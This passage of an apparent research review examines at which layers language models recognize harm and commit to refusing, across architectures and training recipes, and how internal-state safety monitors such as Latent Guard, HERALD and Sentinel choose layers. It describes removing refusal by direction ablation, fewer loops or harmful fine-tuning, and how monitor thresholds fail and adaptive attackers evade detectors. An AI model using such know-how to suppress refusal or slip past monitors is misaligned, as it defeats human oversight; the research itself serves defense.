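In the two mixture-of-experts models with detailed layer profiles, harm is again detectable at earlier layers than those where refusal takes its final form. In GPT-OSS-20B, harm could be detected well before refusal consolidated. In Sarvam-30B, harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart at a middle layer, while the refusal-related change kept growing up to the output.

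It's hard to attribute anything about these profiles to the experts themselves, because both models also write out reasoning before they reply, which by itself can delay the appearance of a refusal. Hadetskyi and colleagues' finding that refusal is spread over more layers in mixture-of-experts models is more specific to the architecture. This may be because different requests pass through different experts, so no single layer handles refusal the same way for all of them. A fair test would compare a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one trained on the same data, with neither writing out its reasoning.

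### State-space models

A state-space model has no attention. Instead, it carries a running summary of the text, called the hidden state, from one token to the next, and updates it through a calculation called a scan. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied refusal mainly in Falcon-Mamba-7B, where each layer computes

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A} h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

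Here $x_t$ is the input for token $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. Training fixes $A$ and $D$, while $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ depend on the current token. The step size controls how much the token changes the hidden state. With $A = -1$ and $B_t = 1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds a tenth of the input, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and adds twice the input.

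Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes on each of these quantities, using harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording. A classifier given only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. The probes scored 0.99 on the layer's output, 0.95 on the step size, 0.79 on $B_t$ and 0.78 on $C_t$.

Harm could also be read from the step size in five Mamba models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.99. These were base models, so recognizing harm evidently doesn't require safety training, as in the transformers that Lee and colleagues tested.

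Falcon-Mamba's step size is a good place to read whether a prompt is harmful, but the model does not seem to need it to refuse. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant average, harm stayed just as readable at the layer's output, and the model refused 23 of 24 prompts instead of 22. The information about harm also reaches the output by other routes.

The harm signal in Falcon-Mamba appears to be much the same as in a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a rotation between the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and those of Falcon-Mamba. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so it can do little to create a match that isn't there. On the prompt category where Falcon-Mamba's own probe did worst, that probe scored 0.78 and one carried over from Llama scored 0.75. Removing Llama's refusal direction after the same rotation raised harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%,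 similar to the 41.5% from removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. Removing a random direction gave 9.0%.

However, a shared direction doesn't imply a shared depth. The study identifies places within a layer, but it doesn't include a layer-by-layer swap to show when the model commits to refusing. Its advice on choosing layers differs even between two models of the same type. In Falcon-Mamba, steering worked at layers chosen by how well harm can be read from their output. In Falcon3-Mamba, that rule picked early layers where steering disrupted the text, and choosing by the step size worked better.

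Falcon-Mamba has no MLPs, so it also can't fully fit the account by Weng and colleagues, in which MLPs turn harm information from attention into refusal words. Recognition could still come before refusal, but the same kind of component would have to handle both. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of attention and state-space parts, removing the transferred direction from the state-space outputs raised harmful answers from 8.9% to 93.3%, while removing it from the attention outputs raised them only to 16.7%.

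By contrast, Codestral-Mamba-7B, a coding model with a newer version of the scan, rarely refuses. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.95 in 61 of its 64 layers, but adding its supposed refusal direction never produced a coherent refusal. Measuring only how well each layer separates harmful from harmless prompts would therefore make the model look as if it had a well-developed safety mechanism.

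### Looped models

Some recent models apply the same layers several times. Each repetition is called a loop, and whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0, \ldots, r-1,$$

where $f$ is the repeated block of layers, $x$ is the input, $h_k$ is the internal state after $k$ loops and $r$ is the number of loops. Stopping early saves computation without changing any weights.

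Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, measured how refusal changes when recurrent-depth models stop early. Most of their results come from the Ouro models, which normally run their whole stack of layers four times. They used the refusal gap, the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, so that a model that refuses everything scores zero.

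| Model | Harm AUROC, 1 loop | Harm AUROC, 4 loops | Refusal gap, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 4 loops | Cosine of the 1-loop and 4-loop refusal directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.264 | 0.737 | 0.412 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.133 | 0.827 | 0.486 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.463 | 0.834 | 0.842 |

After one loop, the models' internal states show whether a request is harmful almost as clearly as after four, but the models are much worse at refusing the right requests. Refusal is also worse at settings that someone might well choose to save money. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on grade-school math problems, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

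Stopping early resembles the logit lens, because it applies the model's output step to an earlier state. The low refusal gap might mean only that the state isn't yet in the right format for output. This can't be the whole explanation, since Ouro-2.6B-Thinking wrote coherent answers to 96% of harmful prompts after one loop. The smaller Thinking model provides weaker evidence against it, because the team discarded most of its one-loop answers as broken text.

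One loop of Ouro is a complete pass through its layers and a quarter of its full computation. The results show that recognition needs fewer passes than reliable refusal, but they can't show at which layer of the first pass harm becomes readable.

### Why the refusal direction settles later

The last column of the table suggests that the early refusal signal is poorly aligned with the final refusal direction. In Ouro-1.4B, the refusal direction after one loop has a cosine of only 0.412 with the one after four, so a signal of length 10 along the early direction would measure only about 4 along the final one. A new probe can find the signal in any direction, but the output step is fixed and responds to the signal only as far as the early direction overlaps with the final one. When Azizi and colleagues scored the one-loop states along the final direction alone, the AUROC was 0.880 instead of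 0.960.

Their explanation is that ordinary safety training evaluates only the final output. Information about harm appears early because it helps the model understand a request from the start. The direction that produces refusals needs to be present only by the last loop, and nothing in the training makes it form sooner.

The interventions partly support this. Adding the final refusal direction after one loop of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, the same change raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts, so it hardly improved the gap between them. The refusal direction seems to be part of what the shallow models lack, but not always the main part.

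The explanation also only partly fits the differences between models. As expected, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has the most settled direction after one loop and keeps the largest share of its refusal gap. But Ouro-1.4B has the least settled direction and still keeps 36% of its gap, more than the 16% that Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps.

Ordinary models lose these abilities in the opposite order. When the team removed two of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, the model kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its math accuracy. This suggests that the last part of the computation matters more for refusal in looped models than one would guess from ordinary ones. It doesn't mean that Qwen3 decides whether to refuse before it works out an answer, because removing layers damages a model in a way that stopping a loop early doesn't.

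The number of loops a model needs also varies between requests, so a single depth for the whole model would hide a good deal of variation. Choosing the smallest sufficient number for each prompt in hindsight would give Ouro-1.4B a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.5 loops. Hindsight inflates this figure because it gives each prompt several chances to come out right.

### Training at random depths

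If refusal comes late because the training signal is applied only after the last loop, applying it after earlier loops should make refusal come earlier. Azizi and colleagues trained copies of Ouro-1.4B on the same refusal data in two ways. One applied the signal only after the last loop, and the other applied it after a randomly chosen loop for each example.

With one loop, both copies almost stopped helping with harmful requests. But the copy with ordinary training also refused 86.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 58.5% for the copy trained at random depths. The refusal gap, meaning the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, was 0.118 with ordinary training and 0.399 with random depths. Across three runs of each method, the smallest gap with random depths (0.371) was well above the largest with ordinary training (0.118). Accuracy on math problems at full depth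 was the same as in the released model.

The method also worked on Huginn-0125, which repeats only its middle layers and normally runs about 32 loops. After ordinary safety training, Huginn helped with 3.1% of harmful requests at full depth but 19.4% at four loops. After training at random depths, it helped with at most 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32 loops.

A model that refuses more than half of harmless prompts after one loop is not very usable, so early refusal is still cruder than late refusal. But both copies of Ouro had the same architecture and number of loops, and differed only in the point at which their output was checked during training. Refusal therefore appears late in looped models at least partly because of how they are trained.

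### The order recurs, but the layer varies

In ordinary transformers, mixture-of-experts models and looped models, a request's harmfulness can be read from the model's internal state before refusal is complete, wherever researchers have measured both. For state-space models, the evidence covers only harm recognition and the existence of a refusal direction, not whether recognition comes before refusal.

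The recurring order, recognition of harm before commitment to refusal, is mostly expected, since a model has to detect harm before it can refuse because of it. The gap between the two is more informative, but nobody has measured it the same way across families. Among the models compared here, only Llama-3.1-8B has both an upper and a lower limit on the depth at which it commits to refusing.

The easiest next step would be to extend the swap sweep to every layer of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same pairs of requests as for Llama. If swaps stopped having an effect by about 0.55 of the depth in both models, the difference between families would be small enough to ignore for most purposes. If swaps still had an effect at 0.8 in one of them, estimates from Llama would be a poor guide to other models.

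Researchers would need to train new models to separate the effects of architecture and training. They could train an ordinary transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, a state-space model and a looped model on the same text and the same refusal examples, with several runs of each. They would then swap harm information at every layer, and in the looped model at every layer of every loop. If runs of the same architecture committed at similar depths, but those depths differed from the other architectures', the architecture would be setting the depth. If changing the refusal examples shifted the depth of commitment as much as changing the architecture did, differences between model families would mostly reflect how their developers trained them.

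## Whether training moves the depth

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict ordinary text and takes up most of the computation. Post-training then teaches it to answer requests and to refuse some of them. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example replies, followed by preference optimization, in which the model learns to favor the better of two replies. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies.

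Two companies can post-train the same pretrained model with different data and methods. If those differences change the depth at which a model recognizes harm or commits to refusing, a measurement on one company's chat model may not hold for the other's, even though both share an architecture and pretraining.

### OLMo-3 before and after it learned to refuse

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are versions of the model from many points in its training. Reblitz-Richardson used 25 of them to track moral content, which separates texts about right and wrong from neutral ones. A probe told the two kinds of text apart perfectly at every checkpoint. The directions that carry moral content formed early, with a cosine of 0.869 to their mature form at step 1,000 of pretraining and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then turned them by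 about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757, and they stayed there through the later stages.

The refusal direction changed much more than the moral ones between the pretrained model and the finished chat model. Reblitz-Richardson extracted it from both models using the same kinds of prompts, and the two versions had a cosine of only 0.155. The cosine would have been about 0.76 if SFT had turned this direction only as far as the moral ones. The pretrained model does have a faint precursor, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. Over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the precursor's cosine with the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it was not developing into that direction.

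Moral content is only a rough stand-in for harmfulness. In OLMo-3, about three quarters of the information that affects refusal lies outside the moral directions. Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness itself through 39 checkpoints of the same model. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, they computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. Their exploratory report has probably had little outside review, because an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected it.

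These directions separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When the test prompts expressed the same requests in different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the early success therefore came from word cues, which could also explain why a probe detected moral content perfectly so early.

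Maruyama and Pace also tested whether directions from one checkpoint work at another. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but much less well after post-training. Those from about step 80,000 (less than a tenth of the way through pretraining) onward also worked in the post-trained models, and directions from the post-trained models worked on checkpoints back to about the same step. Shared vocabulary may account for some of the transfer, because the test used the original prompts. Steering gives independent support, since directions from step 100,000 onward changed how often the finished chat model refused, although directions from post-trained checkpoints had a much stronger effect.

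*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found no working refusal direction in the pretrained version of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B. One was present after SFT and was stronger after the later stages. In both OLMo models, refusal largely developed during post-training, though OLMo-3 could already represent harmfulness long before that.

### Why recognition should move less than commitment

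All post-training recipes for a given pretrained model start with the same harm signal. Post-training can strengthen or rotate this signal without rebuilding it at another layer. The probe results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with this. In all three models they compared with their pretrained versions, a layer that scored highest before safety training also scored highest after it. This evidence is weak because they tested only four layers per model and the upper three scored almost the same.

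Post-training also leaves factual knowledge at the same layers. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) patched states between true and false statements to find where Llama-3.1-8B stores the information that distinguishes them. The maps for the pretrained model and Meta's chat version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

Post-training can connect harm to refusal at different depths. The harm signal stays in the residual stream up to the top layers, so a component at layer 12 or layer 25 could learn to respond to it, and the model might give the same reply either way. The training data, the training method or chance could determine which layer responds.

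Training can move the depth only so far, because the refusal signal has to reach the template tokens and enough layers must remain after that to turn it into words. Pretraining may also favor certain layers. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction from a chat model also works in its pretrained version, while the pretrained model's own direction has little effect in the chat model. The pretrained layers apparently respond to a refusal signal that they don't yet produce. Different training recipes might therefore all build on the layers that already respond.

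The depth at which a model recognizes harm is therefore more likely to stay the same across training recipes than the depth at which it commits to refusing, but this is an inference. Maruyama and Pace chose layer 15 because it worked best in the finished chat model, then used it for every checkpoint. If the harm signal had moved from layer 12 to layer 15 during training, they would have seen only a stronger signal at layer 15. Nobody seems to have swapped harm information layer by layer at successive stages of training. That experiment would show when the commitment depth appears and whether it shifts.

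### How much the layer varies under a single recipe

Two models trained with the same recipe can give different layers, because training involves chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide a way to estimate this variation in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took three 16-layer models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed for pretraining. They then made four post-trained versions of each, changing only the order of the post-training examples. For each of the twelve resulting models, they chose a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' procedure. The table gives each direction's layer and, in brackets, its token position, where −1 is the last token of the template.

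| Pretraining run | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 (−7) | 9 (−7) | 9 (−7) | 10 (−1) |
| 2 | 9 (−6) | 11 (−2) | 9 (−1) | 11 (−2) |
| 3 | 10 (−7) | 11 (−7) | 10 (−7) | 10 (−7) |

The chosen layers range from 9 to 11 in a 16-layer model. That difference is an eighth of the model's depth, equivalent to four layers in a 32-layer model. In the second pretraining run, changing the order of the examples alone moved the layer by two. The token position varies even more, from the first of the seven template positions to the last.

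The true variation could be larger, because the procedure's depth filter excludes every layer above 11, and in three models the procedure chose layer 11. In five of the twelve models, no direction passed all the filters, so Chang and colleagues dropped one filter for those models. The procedure also doesn't always choose the most effective layer. In one model, it chose a direction from layer 9, although a direction from layer 11 suppressed refusal more.

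The chosen layer is the same in 8 of 18 pairs of models from the same pretraining run (44%), compared with 11 of 48 pairs from different runs (23%). This suggests that pretraining influences the choice, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three runs.

A study that trains one model per recipe therefore can't attribute a difference of a few layers to the recipe. This applies only to the layer that the selection procedure picks. The commitment depth could vary more or less than that layer does, and nobody has measured it across repeated training runs.

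### Different recipes on the same pretrained model

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu-3-8B-DPO were both trained from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Their transition depths, the layers where a patch from the intact model restores refusal in a damaged copy, are similar. In the heavily damaged copies that Lee and colleagues tested, Llama's average was two layers higher than Tulu's, less than the standard deviation of about three and a half layers among the Llama copies. In a separate set, the transition was at layer 15 in every copy of both models.

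The match is less informative than one between very different recipes would be, because Meta and Ai2 both used SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). But when the damaging training could change only the layers above a boundary, a patch restored refusal two layers above the boundary in Tulu, and not until about ten layers above it in Llama. The boundaries were at different layers (15 and 17), so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the recipes left the upper layers in different states.

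Du and colleagues also applied Arditi and colleagues' procedure to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the pretrained model, Ai2's SFT version, and Meta's chat model. The procedure selected layer 11 in all three, and only the token position changed. It selected layer 13 in Qwen1.5-0.5B and layer 23 in Gemma-2-9B, both before and after post-training.

These exact matches are closer than the variation among Chang's models would suggest. But some of the matching models had not yet had any safety training, so layer 11 can't be where safety training placed the decision to refuse. The procedure more likely finds the layer where the model's states for harmful and harmless prompts differ most cleanly. The matches therefore suggest that recognition stays at the same depth, but they give no evidence that commitment does.

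In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared methods that differ more from one another. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on replies that explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering or refusing, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization. At each layer, they measured the length of the refusal direction relative to the average length of the model's states, which corrects for the states growing longer in later layers.

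With SFT and ORPO, the relative length of the refusal direction peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and at layers 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. With reasoning-based training, it rose gradually across the layers of both models without a sharp peak. In Gemma, ORPO did not follow this pattern, and the direction grew unusually long in the late layers. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training.

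Nguyen and colleagues interpret the gradual rise to mean that reasoning-based training spreads refusal over more layers. It could also mean that a model trained to reason first can leave more of the decision until after it has processed the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that whether a reasoning model refuses can depend on what it writes.

The methods also differed in how well they taught refusal. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 34.3% after SFT, 6.7% after reasoning-based training and 1.2% after ORPO. A difference in depth could therefore reflect how strongly a model refuses rather than the method used to train it. ORPO also used different training data, because it needs pairs of better and worse replies.

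Nguyen and colleagues also patched whole states at each layer and found the largest effects in late layers, whatever the training method. Like other whole-state patching results, this is weak evidence of the depth at which a model commits to refusing.

None of these comparisons includes representation-level safety training, which acts on a model's internal states as well as its replies. One such method, circuit breakers, trains a model to disrupt harmful internal states as they form. The developer chooses the layers where this happens, so these methods are probably the most likely to move the depth. Azizi and colleagues showed that in looped models, applying the training signal at earlier points makes refusal work better there, so the architecture doesn't entirely fix the depth.

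### What a fair comparison of recipes would need

In the missing experiment, researchers would train copies of the same pretrained model, each with a different method: SFT, preference optimization, reasoning-based training or a representation-level method. They would use the same harmful and harmless requests for every copy and train until all the copies refuse equally often. They would then swap harm information at every layer of each copy.

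To test whether training moves the depth, researchers would have to repeat each recipe several times. In Chang's models, the chosen layer had a standard deviation of about 0.8 layers within a pretraining run. If the commitment depth varied as much, researchers would need about ten runs per recipe for an 80% chance of detecting a one-layer shift in a 16-layer model, or three or four runs for a two-layer shift.

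Every training recipe should also use the same refusal wording. Labunets found that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions than training on refusals that all begin the same way. If the wording varies between recipes, a difference between SFT and preference optimization might come from the example refusals rather than the training method.

Testing a single pretrained model would not be enough either. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compared six versions of one model that differed only in the last 1% of pretraining. The versions refused at similar rates after SFT but diverged after the same DPO training. The study measured only behavior, but if such a small change in pretraining can alter how a recipe affects refusal rates, it might also alter how the recipe affects depth.

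### Harmful training moves the transition upward

Training can also remove refusal, and the evidence for how this affects the transition depth is clearer. Lee and colleagues damaged copies of six models by training them on between 5 and 100 harmful examples. In all six, the transition depth rose with the number of examples.

Training on 25 examples was enough to produce the full rise in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The rise was about 6 layers in Llama, measured from the copies trained on 5 examples, and about 15 layers in Qwen, measured from the copies trained on 10.

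The upward movement in all six models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models come from only four pretrained families. If the transition were equally likely to move up or down in each family, it would move up in all four about 6% of the time. However, the researchers had to leave out copies that still refused, and they expect this to make the depths for small numbers of examples look too high. The real movement may be larger than the measured one.

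The higher transition in the damaged copies more likely reflects damage to the upper layers than a commitment to refusing at a higher layer, since these copies hardly refuse at all. However, the transition doesn't simply follow where training changed the weights most. Between 50 and 100 examples, the bulk of the weight changes moved to higher layers in all four models where the team measured this, while the transition stayed in place.

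The team used one training method and took all the harmful examples from one dataset, so other harmful training might move the transition by a different amount. Still, the rise in Llama and Qwen is far larger than the two-layer difference between Llama and Tulu, which had different safety training. The transition depth published for one version of an open model may therefore be far from the depth in a fine-tuned version.

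## Which layers a monitor should read

A monitor flags requests and replies that seem dangerous while a model is in use. Some monitors are separate language models that read the text. Others are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal states, which takes little extra compute because the model already computes those states. The designer of such a classifier has to choose which layers and tokens it reads, and whether it looks for signs that the model has recognized harm or that it is about to refuse.

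The choice between harm and refusal matters mainly when the model makes a mistake. The table shows idealized outcomes.

| Request | The model's reply | Alarm if the monitor reads harm | Alarm if the monitor reads refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly harmful | Refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak that suppresses only refusal | Answer | Yes | No |
| Harmful, in a way the model doesn't recognize | Answer | No | No |
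| Harmless, but with a dangerous-looking word | Refusal | No | Yes |

A monitor that reads refusal mostly flags requests the model is about to refuse anyway and misses successful jailbreaks, which are the main reason to have a monitor. Reading harm is therefore the better default, but reading refusal as well is still useful. A high harm signal with a low refusal signal suggests a jailbreak, and the reverse suggests the model is about to refuse a harmless request.

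Detecting harmfulness takes more care than detecting refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent, so a monitor trained only on violent requests might miss fraud. They also checked several tokens near the end of the prompt, and only the last token of the request had states that grouped by harmfulness. A monitor that reads the last template token may therefore detect mostly refusal, whichever layer it uses.

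### Latent Guard

Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, checks whether the model has recognized a request as harmful. It uses the two reference groups described earlier, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and classifies a new request by which group the model's internal state falls into. If it detects harm, the system can, for example, cut off the reply.

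The team compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The test included jailbreak prompts that had already worked on the protected model. On prompts that use persuasion, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly when it read Qwen2's states, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two were closer on the other jailbreak techniques. Latent Guard was also especially good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

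The 75% detection rate covers only harmful prompts, and a guard that flagged every prompt would score 100%. The result on wrongly refused requests is some evidence that Latent Guard doesn't flag everything, but a designer would also need its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Latent Guard missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, so some of these attacks probably weaken the harm signal as well as the refusal signal.

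### A fixed threshold can fail after fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also report that Latent Guard withstands malicious fine-tuning, because training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal harm signal. Lee and colleagues' probes partly confirm this, since they still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in models that had stopped refusing. But a deployed monitor also needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm.

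Suppose harmful requests score around 8 and harmless ones around 2, with the threshold at 5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 6, harmful requests score around 2 and harmless ones around −4. The scores still rank the requests as well as before, but no request reaches 5, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

Probes were often inaccurate in the damaged models too. Lee and colleagues kept each probe's original threshold and measured its accuracy in 72 cases, covering six models, four depths and three training runs. Half of the prompts were harmful, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 cases, and it tended to be lowest where the scores had moved furthest (rank correlation −0.80).

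An operator can reset the threshold without any harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tested this on four of the models by setting the threshold so that 95% of 100 harmless prompts scored below it. The table gives the resulting accuracy for three models on 200 harmful prompts and 100 other harmless ones. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 33% accurate on this set.

| Model | Relative depth 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
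| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84–94% | 81–92% | 45–73% | 76–83% |

The lowest layer did best in all three models, probably because its state has passed through fewer altered layers. In the intact Llama and OLMo models, probes at all four depths were almost equally accurate. A designer who picks a layer by its score on the intact model could therefore gain almost no accuracy and end up with a probe that works poorly after fine-tuning.

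These figures are somewhat optimistic because the probes were trained on the same prompts. In the stricter test on Llama with new prompts, resetting the threshold raised accuracy from 60% to 71%, averaged with equal weight on harmful and harmless prompts. The false-alarm rate was between 4% and 9%, against a target of 5%. At the lowest layer, the improvement was not clearly different from zero, so the advantage of low layers needs checking on each model.

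Resetting the threshold can also lower accuracy. In the first test, it did so in 4 of Llama's 12 cases. After harmless fine-tuning, it did so at every depth, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Operators should therefore check whether the scores have moved before changing the threshold.

The boundary between Latent Guard's two groups acts as a threshold, so if the reference groups come from the intact model, a large enough shift from fine-tuning could put every request on the harmless side, even with the harm signal still present. Zhao and colleagues saw little change in the models they fine-tuned, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest this won't hold for every model and kind of fine-tuning.

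### Following harm through every layer

A detector that reads a single layer can't use the way the harm signal changes from one layer to the next. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector called HERALD that does. For each layer $l$, they compute a harm direction $v^{(l)}$ and measure how closely the state at the last prompt token, $x^{(l)}$, points along it:

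$$v^{(l)} \propto \big(S^{(l)}\big)^{-1}\big(\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big), \qquad p_l = \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v^{(l)}\big).$$

This is the difference in means, corrected for how much states vary within each group. The matrix $S^{(l)}$ measures that variation, and inverting it gives less weight to features that differ a lot among prompts of the same kind, such as length or style. The value $p_l$ tends to rise from layer to layer on harmful prompts, while it stays flat or fluctuates on harmless ones. HERALD summarizes the curve in seven numbers, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the onset layer, where it first passes a set level. A network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt.

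Mohammad and Bayazıt tested which layers the detector needs. They scored it by its average F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms.

| Layers read | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| 11–21 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| 22–32 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Best eight layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
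| All 32 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The lowest third of the layers is clearly the weakest, and the middle and upper thirds are nearly equal. Reading every layer scores only about one point higher than reading the best single layer, although the comparison favors the single layer because the experimenters chose it after seeing the results. When they gave a network of the same size Llama's 32 raw values instead of the seven summary numbers, it scored 85.2, slightly below the best single layer. The small gain therefore seems to depend on how the detector summarizes the curve.

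A linear classifier on the embedding layer, which contains little more than the prompt's words, averaged between 79.0 and 84.7 across four models, while HERALD averaged between 84.7 and 89.3. Most of HERALD's performance may therefore come from vocabulary. The best of four unnamed guard models averaged 87.8, higher than HERALD on three of the four models. On a benchmark of jailbreaks, HERALD beat every guard only when it read OLMo-2-7B (98.4 against 96.9). It scored 92.1 to 95.8 with the other three models, although Mohammad and Bayazıt write that it beat every guard with all four.

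HERALD's false-alarm rate averaged 1.1% to 1.4% over seven sets of harmless prompts, including math problems and code, which caused no false alarms. On Alpaca, which is closer to ordinary chat, the rate was 2.9% to 6.1%.

The onset layer varied with the type of harm. In Llama, it averaged 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. The lower layers may be responding to the format of a jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario, in which case a harmless prompt in the same format might also set off the monitor. Mohammad and Bayazıt instead say that jailbreaks reveal their intent gradually, but this explanation is less likely because it would seem to predict a late onset.

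The best layers for detecting harm may also differ from the layers where the model uses that information. When the team removed the harm direction from Llama at the layer where the curve rose most steeply, usually between 14 and 18, refusals of 200 jailbreak prompts fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 left refusals at 88% to 89%. Yet for detection, the top third of Llama's layers was at least as good as the middle third.

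### Layers with different blind spots

Neighboring layers contain nearly the same information, so a detector might need only a few well-separated ones. Liu, He and colleagues used this principle to choose layers for a detector called Sentinel (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026).

They train a probe on every layer and discard the weak ones. They then record how strongly each remaining probe responds to differently disguised versions of harmful prompts. Starting with the most accurate layer, they add another only if its pattern of responses differs enough from those of all the layers already chosen. Suppose layers 10 and 11 both catch 90% of prompts with a misleading introduction and 40% of those with a misleading ending, while layer 20 catches 40% of the first kind and 90% of the second. Adding layer 11 to layer 10 gains almost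 nothing, but adding layer 20 covers both disguises.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text placed before the harmful request weakened detection in the upper layers but left it strong in the lower ones. Text placed after the request mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers. The selection procedure chose layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of 32 in Llama, and 1, 3, 6, 8, 14 and 20 of 28 in Qwen.

These lists are a poor guide to other kinds of harm, because the 1,000 harmful training prompts all described sexual images. The 1,000 harmless ones described scenes at home. Layer 1 is probably on both lists because the two sets of prompts use different words, even though Liu and colleagues matched their structure.

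Sentinel's accuracy was 91% on a set of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, compared with 72% for the best of three other detectors that use a model's internals. Its average accuracy over four other datasets was 91% to 94%, depending on the model, compared with 58% for Llama Guard. However, several of these datasets contain mostly prompts for image generators, which resemble Sentinel's training data. On the most varied of the four, which includes tweets, Sentinel's AUROC was 0.60 to 0.78, while an ordinary text classifier for explicit content reached 0.84. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it doesn't show how often Sentinel would interrupt legitimate users.

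The strongest argument for reading several layers comes from a test against attackers who knew exactly how the detector worked. They always evaded the version that read a single layer, but evaded the version that read several layers at most 58% of the time. Prompt changes that lowered the harm score at one layer often raised it at another. Because the detector can still fail this often, it needs other safeguards.

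### A harm signal that falls before the output

The top layers may be unreliable for some attacks. Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, tracked 300 sets of prompts through the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B. Each set contained a base prompt, a variant meant to be harmful and a paraphrase of the base prompt. With $d$ for the cosine distance between two internal states, the harm signal at each layer is

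$$d(\text{base},\ \text{variant}) - d(\text{base},\ \text{paraphrase}).$$

Subtracting the second distance removes the effect of merely changing the wording. For ordinary harmful prompts, the signal grew until layers 75 to 77 and then fell 6% to 13% by the last layer. For 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell 51% by the last layer.

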